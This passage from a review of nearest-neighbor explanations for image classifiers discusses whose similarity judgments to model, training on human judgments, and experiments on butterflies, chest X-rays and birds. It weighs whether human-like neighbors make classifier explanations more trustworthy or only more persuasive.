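Born and colleagues acknowledge that their construction may have introduced regularities of this kind, but neither version they compared with the context-dependent one had access to the query. A fairer comparison would include a baseline that uses a fixed similarity to reject the photo farthest from the query. Without that baseline, the results show that knowing the query helps predict people's choices, but not how much of the improvement comes from a change in similarity between the other photos. They also trained the model on individual answers rather than a consensus.

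### Whose judgments?

Even with the context fixed, people with different knowledge may compare the same items on different properties. Medin and colleagues cite a 1981 study by Chi, Feltovich and Glaser, in which novices tended to classify physics problems by surface features and experts by underlying principles. A novice might group two problems because both involve a ramp, while an expert might separate them because only one calls for conservation of energy. Medin and colleagues describe this difference as quite general.

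If expertise also affects how people judge the similarity of medical images, a similarity metric for radiology needs judgments from radiologists, since laypeople might match two chest X-rays by the shape of the ribcage. Liu and colleagues, however, collected crowdworkers' judgments of chest X-rays, which are much easier to obtain than radiologists' judgments.

People without special training also disagree with one another. In the *Aligned Machine* benchmark, Li and colleagues had more than one judgment for 399 of their comparisons. People were unanimous on 28.8 percent of these and evenly split on 24.3 percent. None of the 75 comparisons with at least 11 judgments was unanimous, and their average disagreement corresponds to a split of roughly 70 to 30. For comparisons with three judgments, agreement was only 0.077 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

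Li and colleagues interpret this as a real diversity of views, but some of it could be carelessness or indecision. Nobody judged the same comparison twice, so the data can't distinguish disagreement between people from inconsistency in each person's answers. The repeated triplets in THINGS are better evidence of lasting differences between people, because people matched their own earlier answers much more often than they matched other people's.

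When people differ consistently, fitting a metric to their average judgments can produce a nearest neighbor that none of them would choose. In the earlier example, the new butterfly is at (1, 1). Suppose there is also a third training photo at (2, 2), somewhat different in both color and spots. Someone who looks only at color would choose the photo at (1, 4), and someone who looks only at spots would choose the one at (3, 1). A metric that weights color and spots equally puts the third photo first, at a distance of 1. The NIGHTS dataset avoids this problem by keeping only comparisons on which people agreed, but this excludes the comparisons where it matters most whose judgments a metric follows.

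An alternative is to fit a separate metric for each person or task. CLPIPS is a version of LPIPS refitted to rankings from 20 people, who repeatedly revised a text prompt to make an image generator reproduce a target picture, then ranked their ten attempts by similarity to the target. Refitting raised the rank correlation with people from 0.432 to 0.524. Trinh and colleagues call the metric personalized, but they fitted one version to everyone's rankings and didn't try one for each user, so CLPIPS is better evidence for fitting a metric to a task than to a person. They suggest that some users may care more about color and others about shape, preferences that a single version can only average. They also acknowledge that they haven't directly tested whether the new weights work on unseen images.

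Culture is another possible source of differences. Li and colleagues cite earlier research that found cultural influences, but their English-only benchmark can't measure them. Tversky's participants were Israeli students, Medin and colleagues' were University of Michigan students, and many contributors to the large image datasets were Mechanical Turk workers. Comparing these groups wouldn't isolate culture, because they did different tasks on different items. Judgments can also go out of date, since students today would be unlikely to separate Austria from Hungary by classing Hungary as communist.

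### Alike in the wrong respect

The viceroy and monarch butterflies are both orange and black, but only the viceroy has a black line across its hindwings. Suppose a classifier mistakes a viceroy for a monarch and, to explain its answer, shows a photo of a monarch in the same pose. Most people would rightly say that the two photos are very similar. A metric that agreed with them perfectly would still have selected this neighbor, which matches the viceroy in color and pose but lacks the line that distinguishes the species.

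Tversky's formula shows how much weight the line would need. Say the new photo has nine ordinary features and the line. The monarch photo shares all nine ordinary features, lacks the line and has nothing extra. A second photo, of another viceroy, shares the line and five of the ordinary features, and has four features of its own. If the line counts as much as $w$ ordinary features, then with the same weights as before:

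$$s(\text{new},\text{monarch})=9-0.8w$$

$$s(\text{new},\text{viceroy})=(5+w)-0.8\cdot 4-0.2\cdot 4=1+w$$

When the line counts as one ordinary feature, the monarch scores higher, by 8.2 to 2. The other viceroy scores higher only if $w$ is above about 4.4. An entomologist might well give the line that much weight, but someone who has never heard of viceroys has no reason to. Training on general similarity judgments from the public would therefore tend to favor the monarch.

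When the deciding feature is known, researchers can ask about it directly, for example by having participants match butterflies by their hindwing markings, or they can collect judgments from experts. They could then use a metric such as TPIPS, which measures similarity in a respect the user describes, to find neighbors with matching hindwings. These neighbors would help a person check the label, but if the classifier had relied on the orange color, they would not show why it made a mistake.

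## Do people decide better with neighbors from a more human-like space?

A neighbor that looks right can still mislead, as the monarch photo does for the misidentified viceroy, so it takes an experiment to find out whether more human-like neighbors help people more often than they mislead them. Liu and colleagues tested this directly, once with butterflies and moths and once with chest X-rays. They trained one network on labels alone and another on labels and human similarity judgments. People then classified images with the help of neighbors from one of the networks. The researchers knew of no earlier work on how the choice of space affects neighbor-based explanations.

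### Training on labels and judgments together

The judgments came from a two-alternative forced choice (2AFC) task on visual similarity. Eighty people gave 4,000 answers about butterflies and moths, and 100 people gave 2,000 about X-rays. The researchers then took ResNet-18, a classifier that had already learned from ImageNet, and trained it further to make this loss small:

$$\lambda\Bigl[-\sum_{(x,y)}\log p(y\mid x)\Bigr]+(1-\lambda)\sum_{(r,a,b)}\max\bigl(0,\;d(r,a)-d(r,b)+1\bigr)$$

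The first part is the usual cross-entropy penalty for labels, where $y$ is the correct label of image $x$. The second part applies a penalty like DreamSim's to the human judgments, with a required gap of 1. In this part, $r$ is the reference, $a$ is the image the person chose, $b$ is the one the person passed over, and $d$ is the Euclidean distance between embeddings. The researchers set $\lambda$, which balances the two parts, to 0.5 for their main results. Setting $\lambda=1$ leaves only the label penalty.

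Suppose the reference is a mottled brown moth, and a person chooses another brown moth over a pale green one. If the network puts the brown moth at a distance of 2 and the green one at 1.5, the penalty is 1.5. The penalty disappears once the green moth is at 3 or more. The label penalty can't make this correction, because both candidates are moths.

Some answers conflicted with the labels, for example when someone judged that a reference moth looked more like a butterfly than like another moth. The researchers trained some versions of the network without these answers, which made up about 16 percent of the butterfly data and 21 percent of the X-ray data. They chose one of these versions for the butterfly experiment. It matched 70.7 percent of people's answers on held-out 2AFC questions, compared with 63.1 percent for the label-only network and about 55 percent for LPIPS. The chosen version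 and the label-only network both classified 97.5 percent of the test photos correctly.

### Two ways to display neighbors

The neutral display shows the nearest training example of each class, so for a new moth it shows the nearest moth and the nearest butterfly. The persuasive display shows the nearest example of the class the network predicts and the farthest example of the other class. If the network predicts "moth", the person sees the most similar moth beside the least similar butterfly. In the experiments, neither display revealed the prediction, because the researchers wanted people to focus on similarity.

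Liu and colleagues used the persuasive display to test how well distances in the space match human perception. If they match, the nearest moth should look very similar to the new photo and the farthest butterfly very different, so people should find the choice easy. The researchers don't recommend the display for real use, since it is designed to push people toward the network's answer.

### A simulated person

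Before testing people, the researchers simulated a person and controlled what that person noticed. They generated 2,000 pictures of fictional insects that differed in four features: head size and body size, which determined the class, and tail length and texture, which did not. The simulated person compared insects by a weighted distance over these features and picked the class of whichever example was closer. The researchers trained the human-compatible network on these judgments. The table shows how often the simulated person chose the correct class.

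| What the simulated person notices | Display | Label-only space (%) | Human-compatible space (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the irrelevant features | Neutral | 75.3 | 75.9 |
| Only the irrelevant features | Persuasive | 70.4 | 100 |
| All four features equally | Neutral | 92.9 | 100 |
| All four features equally | Persuasive | 91.9 | 100 |

Someone who looks only at tail length and texture has no basis for telling the classes apart. If the two neighbors in the neutral display matched the new insect equally well on those features, they would be right half the time. The score was 75.9 percent, so the neighbor from the correct class usually matched better. The label-only space did nearly as well, so human-like similarity wasn't the reason.

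With the persuasive display, the same person is right every time. The farthest insect of the other class has such a different tail and texture that the person always picks the class the network predicted, and the network's predictions were almost perfect. The person still notices nothing relevant. The chosen examples lead the person to the network's answer, and would do so equally well if that answer were wrong.

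Closer agreement can also make the neutral display less useful. When the researchers kept the judgments that conflicted with the labels, the simulated person who noticed only irrelevant features scored 60.3 percent, down from 75.9, even though this person saw the neighbors as slightly more similar overall. Someone who pays attention to the wrong features finds a good match from the wrong class as convincing as one from the right class.

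The judgments helped more when the simulated person gave equal weight to one relevant feature and both irrelevant ones, and almost none to the other relevant feature. With the neutral display, accuracy was 89.7 percent for the label-only space and 94.9 percent for the human-compatible space. To check that the judgments weren't helping only by revealing labels, the researchers replaced them with artificial ones that always rated the image of the same class as more similar, and accuracy dropped to 72.3 percent. Accuracy was 96.0 percent with real judgments in which both options came from one class, so they couldn't reveal the label.

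### The results with people

In the butterfly and moth experiment, 30 people in each group classified the 40 test photos. Each photo appeared with one example from each class, in random order. Another group saw random examples of the two classes instead of neighbors. The X-ray experiment used the same design and added a short introduction to reading the images. Participants did not need medical training. The table gives the percentage of images they classified correctly.

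| Examples shown | Butterflies and moths (%) | Chest X-rays (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, human-compatible space | 95.3 | 79.1 |
| Neutral, label-only space | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| Random example of each class | 77.5 | 65.9 |
| Persuasive, human-compatible space | 97.8 | 90.0 |
| Persuasive, label-only space | 79.5 | 77.0 |

The human-compatible space did better in every comparison. With the neutral display, it led the label-only space by 34.8 points for butterflies and 15.3 points for X-rays. Label-only neighbors were no better than random examples for X-rays and much worse for butterflies, so even an accurate network can supply neighbors that confuse people.

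### Why did accuracy rise so much?

Liu and colleagues tested whether the new neighbors looked more like the test photos, which would be the obvious explanation for the result. They showed people a test image with its nearest neighbor of the same class from each space and asked which neighbor was more similar to it. People chose the new neighbor 53.2 percent of the time for butterflies, which is barely distinguishable from an even split, and 51.6 percent of the time for X-rays, which is not distinguishable from one.

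Such a weak preference can't account for a 34.8-point gain. If people had no preference on most photos and always preferred the new neighbor on the rest, a 53.2 percent preference would mean that the new neighbor was clearly better on only about 6 percent of the photos. The two spaces may also have sometimes returned the same photo, since each class had only about 60 training photos, but identical neighbors couldn't have improved accuracy either.

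The other class's neighbor is a more promising explanation. With the neutral display, a person compares two examples, so accuracy depends on the difference in how similar they seem to the new item. Suppose people rate a new moth as 7 out of 10 in similarity to its moth neighbor in both spaces. They have to guess if the butterfly beside it is also rated 7, but nearly everyone picks the moth if the butterfly is rated only 4. Changing only the butterfly could therefore raise accuracy from about 50 percent to nearly 100, even though people asked to compare the two moth neighbors would still have no preference.

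The available evidence suggests the opposite. The researchers never asked people to compare the other class's neighbors, but they ran the comparison with a simulated judge, a third network trained only on the 2AFC answers. It rated the new space's other-class neighbor as closer to the test photo 97.5 percent of the time, which should have made the choice harder. For the two spaces that people later used, the judge also predicted the same accuracy with the neutral display, 87.5 percent.

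People actually scored 95.3 and 60.5 percent, so the judge predicted their behavior poorly. It also predicted that people would prefer the new same-class neighbors 70 percent of the time, but they did so only 53.2 percent of the time. Its result for the other class's neighbors is therefore weak evidence, and the large gain remains unexplained. An easy way to look for the cause would be to show people those neighbors from both spaces and ask the same question as before.

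The X-ray results raise a similar difficulty. On held-out 2AFC answers, the label-only network with a 512-number embedding agreed with people 58.8 percent of the time. Adding the human judgments changed this to 60.2 percent, or to 56.1 percent with the conflicting answers removed. Accuracy rose by 15.3 points although agreement barely changed, so something else that changed in training may have caused the improvement.

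The result may also depend on the particular networks used. The reported p-value for the butterfly gain, about 4 in 10¹⁹, only accounts for variation between participants. They all saw neighbors from the same two trained networks for the same 40 photos, and retraining the networks could have produced different neighbors. In the simulated tests, reducing the label-only embedding from 512 numbers to 50 alone lowered accuracy with the neutral display from 87.5 to 67.5 percent.

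### A classifier that was almost never wrong

The butterfly classifier made one mistake on 40 photos, an accuracy of 97.5 percent, and the X-ray classifiers were about 97 percent accurate. With so few errors, the experiments provide very little evidence about whether neighbors help people notice an error, which is the main reason for having a person check a decision.

The experiments also didn't measure how people respond to advice, since participants never saw a prediction. Someone who accepted every predicted label would have scored 97.5 percent on the butterflies and about 97 percent on the X-rays, compared with 95.3 and 79.1 percent for people using the neutral display. No group worked without examples, so the improvement over random examples doesn't show how much neighbors add to unaided judgment.

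High scores with the persuasive display depend on the classifier being right. Suppose the display leads people to the predicted class 90 percent of the time, whether or not the prediction is correct. With a classifier that is right 97 percent of the time, people would be right 87.6 percent of the time (0.97 × 0.9 + 0.03 × 0.1). If the classifier were right only 60 percent of the time, people would be right 58 percent of the time.

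The task is unusually simple because it has only two classes and the participants are laypeople. They can do well by picking the more similar of two pictures, without knowing what pneumonia looks like. A diagnosis with ten possibilities would require ten neighbors, and several of them would probably be close matches. Liu and colleagues expect their method to help experts too, and describe the work with laypeople as a first step toward involving experts.

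### Neighbors beside a wrong prediction

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested neighbor-based explanations on many more errors in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*. They showed people an image with the classifier's predicted label and confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. Some participants also saw the three nearest training images from the predicted class. The classifier was wrong on two-thirds of the images, and the researchers had subtly altered half of those to cause a mistake.

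For the varied objects in ImageNet, the neighbors raised accuracy from 72.4 percent with the confidence score alone to 76.1 percent. For dog breeds, they lowered it from 61.7 to 57.2 percent. A person who rejected every label would have scored about 67 percent, better than either group did on dog breeds.

The two tasks probably differ because of how similar the confused classes look. If a classifier mistakes a bee-eater for a lorikeet, the nearest lorikeets have a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photo lacks, so people can see the error. If it confuses two similar dog breeds, the nearest dogs of the wrong breed look just like the dog in the photo. The harm was greatest on the altered images. On unaltered dog photos, weighted to reflect how often each kind occurs in practice, people with neighbors reached 82.9 percent, slightly above the classifier's 81.1 percent.

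*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) found the same danger in a larger experiment with birds. Half of the predictions were wrong, and about 60 people used each kind of explanation. People who saw up to five neighbors from the predicted species rejected 33.2 percent of the wrong predictions, while those who saw no neighbors rejected 41.2 percent. The overall scores imply that people with neighbors also accepted about 96 percent of the correct predictions, compared with about 90 percent for those without. The neighbors made people more likely to agree with the classifier, whether or not it was right.

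These two groups judged different images because they worked with different classifiers. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) gave all 274 participants the same 12 bird photos and the same predictions, seven of them correct. Participants first named the species, then saw the prediction and could change their answer. Comparing the two answers separates people who followed a wrong prediction from people who would have made the same mistake anyway.

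| | Prediction only (%) | With two neighbors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to correct advice after a wrong first answer | 41.1 | 49.0 |
| Kept a correct first answer despite wrong advice | 88.8 | 79.3 |
| Final accuracy | 66.9 | 65.4 |

Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so the values in the first two rows should both be high. Casolin and colleagues found no evidence that neighbors helped participants do either, and found that neighbors were associated with more reliance on wrong advice. Accuracy rose by about 7 points from the first answer to the last in both groups. However, the neighbors appeared without labels, and every participant already had a reference photo of each species, so the extra photos may have added little information.

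Casolin and colleagues also describe a clinical comparison by Du and colleagues, which found no significant difference between example-based and feature-based explanations in how often people accepted recommendations. Accepting a recommendation can be right or wrong, so this result alone doesn't show whether either kind of explanation improved decisions.

### Other classes and past mistakes

One reason people tend to agree with the classifier when shown neighbors is that most displays take all the neighbors from the predicted class. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead showed one neighbor from each of the classifier's five most likely species. In a 60-person experiment, people judged whether the predicted species was correct. They were right 64.6 percent of the time with this display and 54.6 percent with five neighbors from the predicted species. They also accepted fewer wrong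 predictions with the new display.

This supports the idea behind the neutral display. When people see a good match from another species, they can tell that the first match isn't conclusive. The paper reports that people in the 2022 experiment accepted 81.5 percent of wrong predictions, but that appears to be the rate for all predictions. They accepted 66.8 percent of the wrong ones, which is still high.

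Another option is to show whether the classifier labeled the neighbors correctly. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) had 26 people either guess whether someone earned more than $50,000 or guess a profession from a biography. Participants first judged 16 cases alone, then judged the same cases with a prediction and an explanation. For half of the cases, the explanation was the two nearest training examples, each with its true and predicted labels.

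With neighbors, people's accuracy rose from 61.1 to 71.1 percent on income and from 60.0 to 71.2 percent on professions. The classifier was right on 62.5 percent of the cases, so people with neighbors did better than either people or the classifier alone. On the cases the classifier got wrong, people with neighbors were about as accurate as people without help. Explanations that showed the weight of each feature, such as age or occupation, lowered accuracy on those cases.

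Chen and colleagues had participants think aloud and identified three reasons people might override a prediction. They sometimes already had a strong view of the answer. One participant, for example, was sure that truck drivers earn well. They could also disagree with how the explanation used a feature, or see a sign that the classifier was unreliable. Two neighbors that it had misclassified were an especially clear sign.

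Across both tasks, when the classifier's prediction was wrong, people reached the correct answer 20 times out of 23 if it had also been wrong on both neighbors, but only 9 times out of 33 if it had been right on both. The similarity of the neighbors was therefore only part of what helped. The labels also showed people how the classifier had performed on similar cases, which a photo alone doesn't show.

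The experiment was small, and nearly three-quarters of the participants either used machine learning often or considered themselves experts. Thinking aloud may also have made them more careful than usual. The counts show only an association, because the researchers didn't vary the neighbors' labels independently of the cases.

### Predicting the classifier

Even if neighbors don't improve people's own answers, they could help people predict what a classifier will do. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Won't You See My Neighbor?* with 149 people and a classifier that sorted photos into baseball and other subjects. Participants labeled each photo themselves, predicted the classifier's label and then learned what it was. In the last two of three rounds, one group also saw each photo's four nearest neighbors.

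By the final round, people shown neighbors correctly predicted 14.3 of the classifier's 20 labels, compared with 12.8 for the others. The difference was statistically clear but modest in practice, because the classifier was right on 14 of the 20 photos, so anyone who always predicted the true label would have scored about 14.

The neighbors also affected people's own labels. That group had labeled 98.9 percent of the photos correctly in the first round, but only 92.4 and 93.4 percent once the neighbors appeared. The other group stayed at about 98 percent. Participants could see what was in the photos, so unfamiliarity with the subject probably doesn't explain the drop. The result fits Medin and colleagues' finding that people interpret an ambiguous drawing to match the one beside it.

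The researchers had deliberately chosen many photos whose neighbors belonged to the other class. They also searched for neighbors on a two-dimensional map, which can't preserve all the distances between the original 4,096-dimensional embeddings. People predicted the classifier better when more of the neighbors matched the label it would give. This is consistent with a warning from Poché and colleagues that a similar example can confuse people if the model makes a different prediction for it than for the new case. Better-chosen neighbors might have had less effect on people's own labels, but Glasgow and colleagues used only one map, so they didn't test this.

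### Experiments that changed the similarity

Most of these experiments can't show whether a more human-like space helps, because every participant who saw neighbors saw ones chosen with the same kind of distance.

| Study | What differed between the conditions | Did the similarity differ? |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Training with or without human judgments; neutral or persuasive display | Yes |
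| Nguyen and colleagues, 2021 | Neighbors, heatmaps or confidence only | No |
| Nguyen and colleagues, 2022 | Neighbors or none; whole images or patches compared; matching patches marked or not | Yes, but the test images and predictions differed too |
| Nguyen and colleagues, 2023 | Neighbors from one class or several | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Neighbors, feature weights or no help | No |
| Glasgow and colleagues | Neighbors or none | No |
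| Casolin and colleagues | Neighbors, feature highlights, both or neither | No |

The 2022 bird experiment is a partial second test. Its ordinary method found neighbors by comparing whole images. Two alternative methods divided each image into a 7 by 7 grid of patches, matched patches between images, and used the five most important matches to reorder the 50 nearest neighbors. A match between two beaks could then count for more than a match between two patches of sky.

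Reordering the neighbors made little difference by itself. People who saw the reordered neighbors as plain photos judged 64.1 percent of the predictions correctly with one patch method and 65.7 percent with the other, compared with 64.8 percent for ordinary neighbors. When boxes marked the matching patches, the scores rose to 67.6 and 69.7 percent. People with the better of these displays rejected 53.5 percent of the wrong predictions, compared with 33.2 percent with ordinary neighbors, though they also rejected more of the correct ones. Seeing which parts the classifier had compared seems to have helped more than getting different neighbors.

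This doesn't contradict the butterfly result, because the researchers hadn't fitted the patch methods to human judgments, and people may not have found the reordered neighbors any more similar. A cleaner test would show everyone the same images and predictions, many of them wrong predictions, and change only the space the neighbors come from.

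## Does agreement make neighbor-based explanations more trustworthy or only more persuasive?

A neighbor that closely resembles a new photo can make people more willing to accept the classifier's label, which helps them when the label is right and harms them when it is wrong. An explanation deserves trust if it gives people good grounds for telling these cases apart. If it raises acceptance in both, it is only persuasive. Lipton notes that trusting a model can mean being confident that it performs well or just feeling at ease with it. Neighbors that better match human similarity judgments could make people feel more at ease without helping them judge the label.

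### Faithful, plausible and persuasive

Jacovi and Goldberg point out that asking people how good an explanation seems can only show whether it is plausible, not whether it is faithful to the model's reasoning, because people who already knew that reasoning wouldn't need an explanation. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the explanation beside it for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, since the judge's decision has legal consequences.

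*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) separates descriptive explanations, which match the model as closely as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some of that accuracy to suit the user's preferences or knowledge. This distinction is about how designers produce an explanation, while plausibility is about how it affects people, so a descriptive explanation can also be plausible.

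Herman doesn't reject all persuasion, since even simplifying an explanation so that a person can follow it is a form of persuasion. Herman worries that user studies can reward explanations for matching users' mistaken beliefs. For example, people who believe that all moths are brown would probably prefer a system that always showed brown moths.

To measure faithfulness, researchers have to decide what counts as a model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests assume that two models reason in the same way if they make the same predictions. This assumption is doubtful, since two people can get the same answer to a sum by different methods. Neighbor-based explanations would fail these tests, because two networks can agree on the label for every moth photo but arrange the photos differently in their embeddings, and the tests count a method as unfaithful if it explains two such networks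 differently.

Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation leaves something out and will fail a strict test in some cases. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers still measure faithfulness indirectly, and their conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

### Voting, looked-up and borrowed neighbors

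The effect of raising agreement with human similarity judgments depends on how a system produces the neighbors it shows. Three different systems could show the same two moths. In the first, the neighbors determine the label by voting (voting neighbors). In the second, a search separate from the decision finds them in the classifier's own embedding space (looked-up neighbors). In the third, they come from a second network built to match human similarity judgments (borrowed neighbors).

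When the neighbors vote on the label, higher agreement can change the system's decisions as well as its explanations. An input may have different nearest neighbors in a more human-like space, and their votes can produce a different label. This can introduce mistakes. For example, in a space fitted to the general public's judgments, a viceroy butterfly's nearest neighbors might all be monarchs, and the system would call it a monarch. But the user would see the examples that caused the error.

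Nguyen and colleagues' method, PCNN, shows one neighbor from each likely class and uses these neighbors to help choose the label. A classifier first assigns a probability to each bird species. A second network, the comparator, then estimates how likely the new photo is to show the same species as its nearest neighbor from each likely species. The system multiplies the two numbers for each species. If the classifier gives 0.5 to Caspian tern and 0.4 to elegant tern, and the comparator gives 0.3 and 0.9, the products are 0.15 and 0.36, so the label changes to elegant tern. This method raised the accuracy of their best bird classifier from 85.8 to 88.6 percent. However, the comparator learned from species labels, so it may not rely on the likeness that a person sees.

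ProtoTree also decides by resemblance, classifying a bird through a series of comparisons with small patches of training photos. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of such models, gives an example in which ProtoTree assigns similarity scores of 0.960 to 0.993 to patches that people may find unlike the bird. The review describes this gap between model and human similarity as unresolved. Closing it would let people check the comparisons that led to the label.

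With looked-up neighbors, raising agreement means changing the classifier's embeddings, but this need not change how it reaches its labels. When there are two labels, the decision depends only on the difference between their scores, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding. Suppose the embedding has two numbers and the difference is simply the first of them. A new photo is at (2, 1), and two training moths are at (2, 6) and (5, 1). The moth at (2, 6) gets the same probability of being a moth as the new photo, but the search returns the moth at (5, 1) because it is closer, at a distance of 3 rather than 5.

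Suppose that training on human judgments moves the moth at (2, 6) to (2, 2). It becomes the nearest neighbor, at a distance of 1, but no label or probability changes. An embedding of 512 numbers has 511 independent directions that affect distances but not the choice between two labels. Looked-up neighbors are therefore only partly faithful. They come from the embedding that the last layer uses, but their distances may depend on directions that the last layer ignores. This weakens the case for training a single network on both labels and similarity judgments, as Liu and colleagues did to keep the neighbors tied to the decision, because the network could learn human similarity mostly in directions that don't affect its labels.

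With borrowed neighbors, the arrangement that Liu and colleagues call persuasion, higher agreement changes only the display. The neighbors can still provide evidence about the new photo. If a human-like search through all the training photos returns mostly butterflies, the user has a reason to doubt the label "moth". Designers should present this evidence as a second opinion. The search can't provide one if it covers only photos with the predicted label.

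As a compromise, Herman suggests creating the most faithful explanation first and adapting it to people in a separate step. For neighbors, a designer could find the 50 nearest photos in the classifier's own space, then display the one that a human-like metric ranks first. The designer could also report how far down the original list that photo was.

### Measuring how well a neighbor explains a label

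Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, split faithfulness into two measurable properties, which they apply to nearest neighbors among other explanations:

$$\text{consistency}=\Pr\bigl(f(x')=f(x)\mid e(x')=e(x)\bigr)$$

$$\text{sufficiency}=\Pr\bigl(f(x')=f(x)\mid e(x)\text{ applies to }x'\bigr)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's label for photo $x$, $e(x)$ is the neighbor shown with it, and $x'$ is another photo the system might receive. Consistency is the chance that two photos shown with the same neighbor also get the same label. It is useless when the system picks neighbors only from photos with the predicted label. Every photo shown with a particular moth then has the label "moth", so consistency is perfect even if the system picks the moth at random.

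Sufficiency is more informative, but it requires a rule for when a neighbor applies to a photo. In one rule that Dasgupta and colleagues consider, a neighbor applies to every photo within a certain distance. Suppose 100 new photos are within that distance of a training photo of a moth in the classifier's own space, and the classifier labels 98 of them "moth". Then sufficiency is 0.98. Suppose also that 100 different photos are close to the same moth photo in a separate human-like space, and the classifier labels only 80 of them "moth". Sufficiency there is 0.80.

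Someone shown the moth as an explanation will probably expect the classifier to give similar-looking photos the same label. With the borrowed space, they can see which photos are similar, but the expectation is wrong one time in five. With the classifier's own space, nearby photos share a label more reliably, but people can't tell which photos are nearby if closeness there doesn't match visible similarity. Dasgupta and colleagues say people should ideally be able to check whether an explanation applies. A space with both high sufficiency and high human agreement would allow this, a benefit of agreement that doesn't depend on persuasion.

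### The argument for trust

The argument that agreement makes neighbors more trustworthy assumes that people can check a comparison only if they can see the similarity behind it. If the network's similarity matches theirs, they can infer from a poor match that the training data contain nothing closer with that label. In a less human-like space, a poor match might only mean that the network measures similarity differently. If poor matches are more common with wrong labels than with right ones, people will notice more errors.

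People do check neighbors in this way when they can. In Chen and colleagues' think-aloud study, participants compared a person's education, age and working hours with those of the two nearest examples. One participant rejected an example as dissimilar because, at that age, the difference between an associate's and a bachelor's degree could matter. Another correctly overrode the prediction "teacher" because the biography mentioned sophisticated art venues, as did two professors' biographies shown beside it. These examples had named features or readable text, so participants could see what they had in common.

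The premise about poor matches is harder to establish. Suppose a classifier is wrong in 20 of 100 cases, and people see a poor match beside 60 percent of the wrong labels and 10 percent of the right ones. Poor matches then appear beside 12 wrong labels and 8 right ones, so a poor match means a 60 percent chance of error, which is a strong warning. But if people see a poor match beside only 12 percent of the wrong labels, the chance of error is about 23 percent, barely higher than the 20 percent for all cases.

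Even when people can see that two examples look alike, they must know which differences matter. Ford and Keane (2022) tested this in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* with 96 English speakers and two sets of handwritten digits, one in ordinary numerals and one in the Kannada script of southern India. Participants saw each digit with the classifier's label and three nearest neighbors, then rated whether the label was correct. They identified 77 percent of the errors on familiar digits but only 43 percent on Kannada digits.

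Participants nevertheless rated the helpfulness of the neighbors shown beside errors on Kannada digits at 3.71 out of 5, compared with 3.49 for errors on familiar digits. Their trust in the system didn't differ significantly between the two scripts. Every participant saw neighbors, so the experiment can't show whether the neighbors helped or hurt. It does show that people can find neighbors helpful while missing most of the errors.

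### The argument that agreement only persuades

The opposing argument has two main premises. The first is that a network can rank photos as people do while relying on different features, such as the leaves behind the moths instead of their wings, so the match reassures people about reasoning they haven't seen. The second is that a neighbor can look just as convincing when the predicted label is wrong. The search can choose any training photo with that label, and a more human-like search is better at finding the most convincing one.

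Suppose a classifier mislabels a butterfly as a moth and shows the nearest training moth as its explanation. Each training moth has a 10 percent chance of looking similar enough to the butterfly for people to accept the label. If the insect really were a moth, the chance would be 30 percent. When the classifier's similarity is unrelated to people's, the neighbor is effectively a random moth, so the chance that people accept the wrong label stays at 10 percent. When it matches people's perfectly, the neighbor is the moth that looks most like the butterfly to them. With 20 moths to choose from, the chance that they accept the wrong label rises to 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent.

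| Neighbor shown | Wrong labels accepted (%) | Right labels accepted (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moth | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Best match of 3 moths | 27 | 66 | 39 |
| Best match of 20 moths | 88 | 99.9 | 12 |

Agreement makes the neighbors more informative when there are few moths to choose from, but less informative when there are many. With 3 moths, a convincing match is much more common beside right labels than wrong ones, but with 20, nearly every label gets one. The probabilities are invented, and real photos aren't independent of one another, but the example shows how a more human-like search could falsely reassure people when the training set is large.

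Experiments confirm that showing people neighbors can make a classifier's errors seem more correct. Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020), in *Play MNIST For Me!*, had 349 people rate a classifier's labels for handwritten digits from 1 (certainly incorrect) to 5. Some saw the three nearest training examples, while others saw three unrelated digits. Neighbors raised the average rating of wrong labels from 1.62 to 1.82 in one experiment and from 1.24 to 1.40 in the other. Ratings of right labels hardly changed.

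The effect is small, and people still recognized the errors as errors. They may also have had good reason to be more lenient, since a 6 labeled "0" is an easier mistake to understand when it appears beside several zeros that look like sixes. A higher rating could mean that people understood the classifier better, rather than that the display fooled them.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested heatmaps, which highlight parts of an image, and prototype models such as ProtoTree, with nearly 1,000 participants in all. Participants found 60 percent of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. When asked to pick the correct prediction from four shown with explanations, they were right about 40 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes HIVE's use of fine-grained ratings, because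 people differ greatly when they put numbers on vague ideas. This criticism doesn't apply to the 40 percent figure, which comes from choices rather than ratings.

There is also evidence that people trust a system more when its reasoning seems similar to theirs. *Position* (2026), which argues that AI should mirror human reasoning, cites research in which dermatologists' trust in a melanoma system rose with the overlap between their explanations and the system's. It also cites research in which military triage experts were more willing to delegate decisions to systems they believed would decide as they did. These findings show that similar reasoning increases trust, but not that the extra trust was justified.

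### What each side can answer

Defenders of human-like neighbors can reply that showing the best match from each class solves the look-alike problem, because two convincing neighbors signal a doubtful case. Critics answer that this works only if people know what to look for. Someone who doesn't know about the black line on a viceroy's hindwings could compare a viceroy and a monarch side by side and still choose the monarch.

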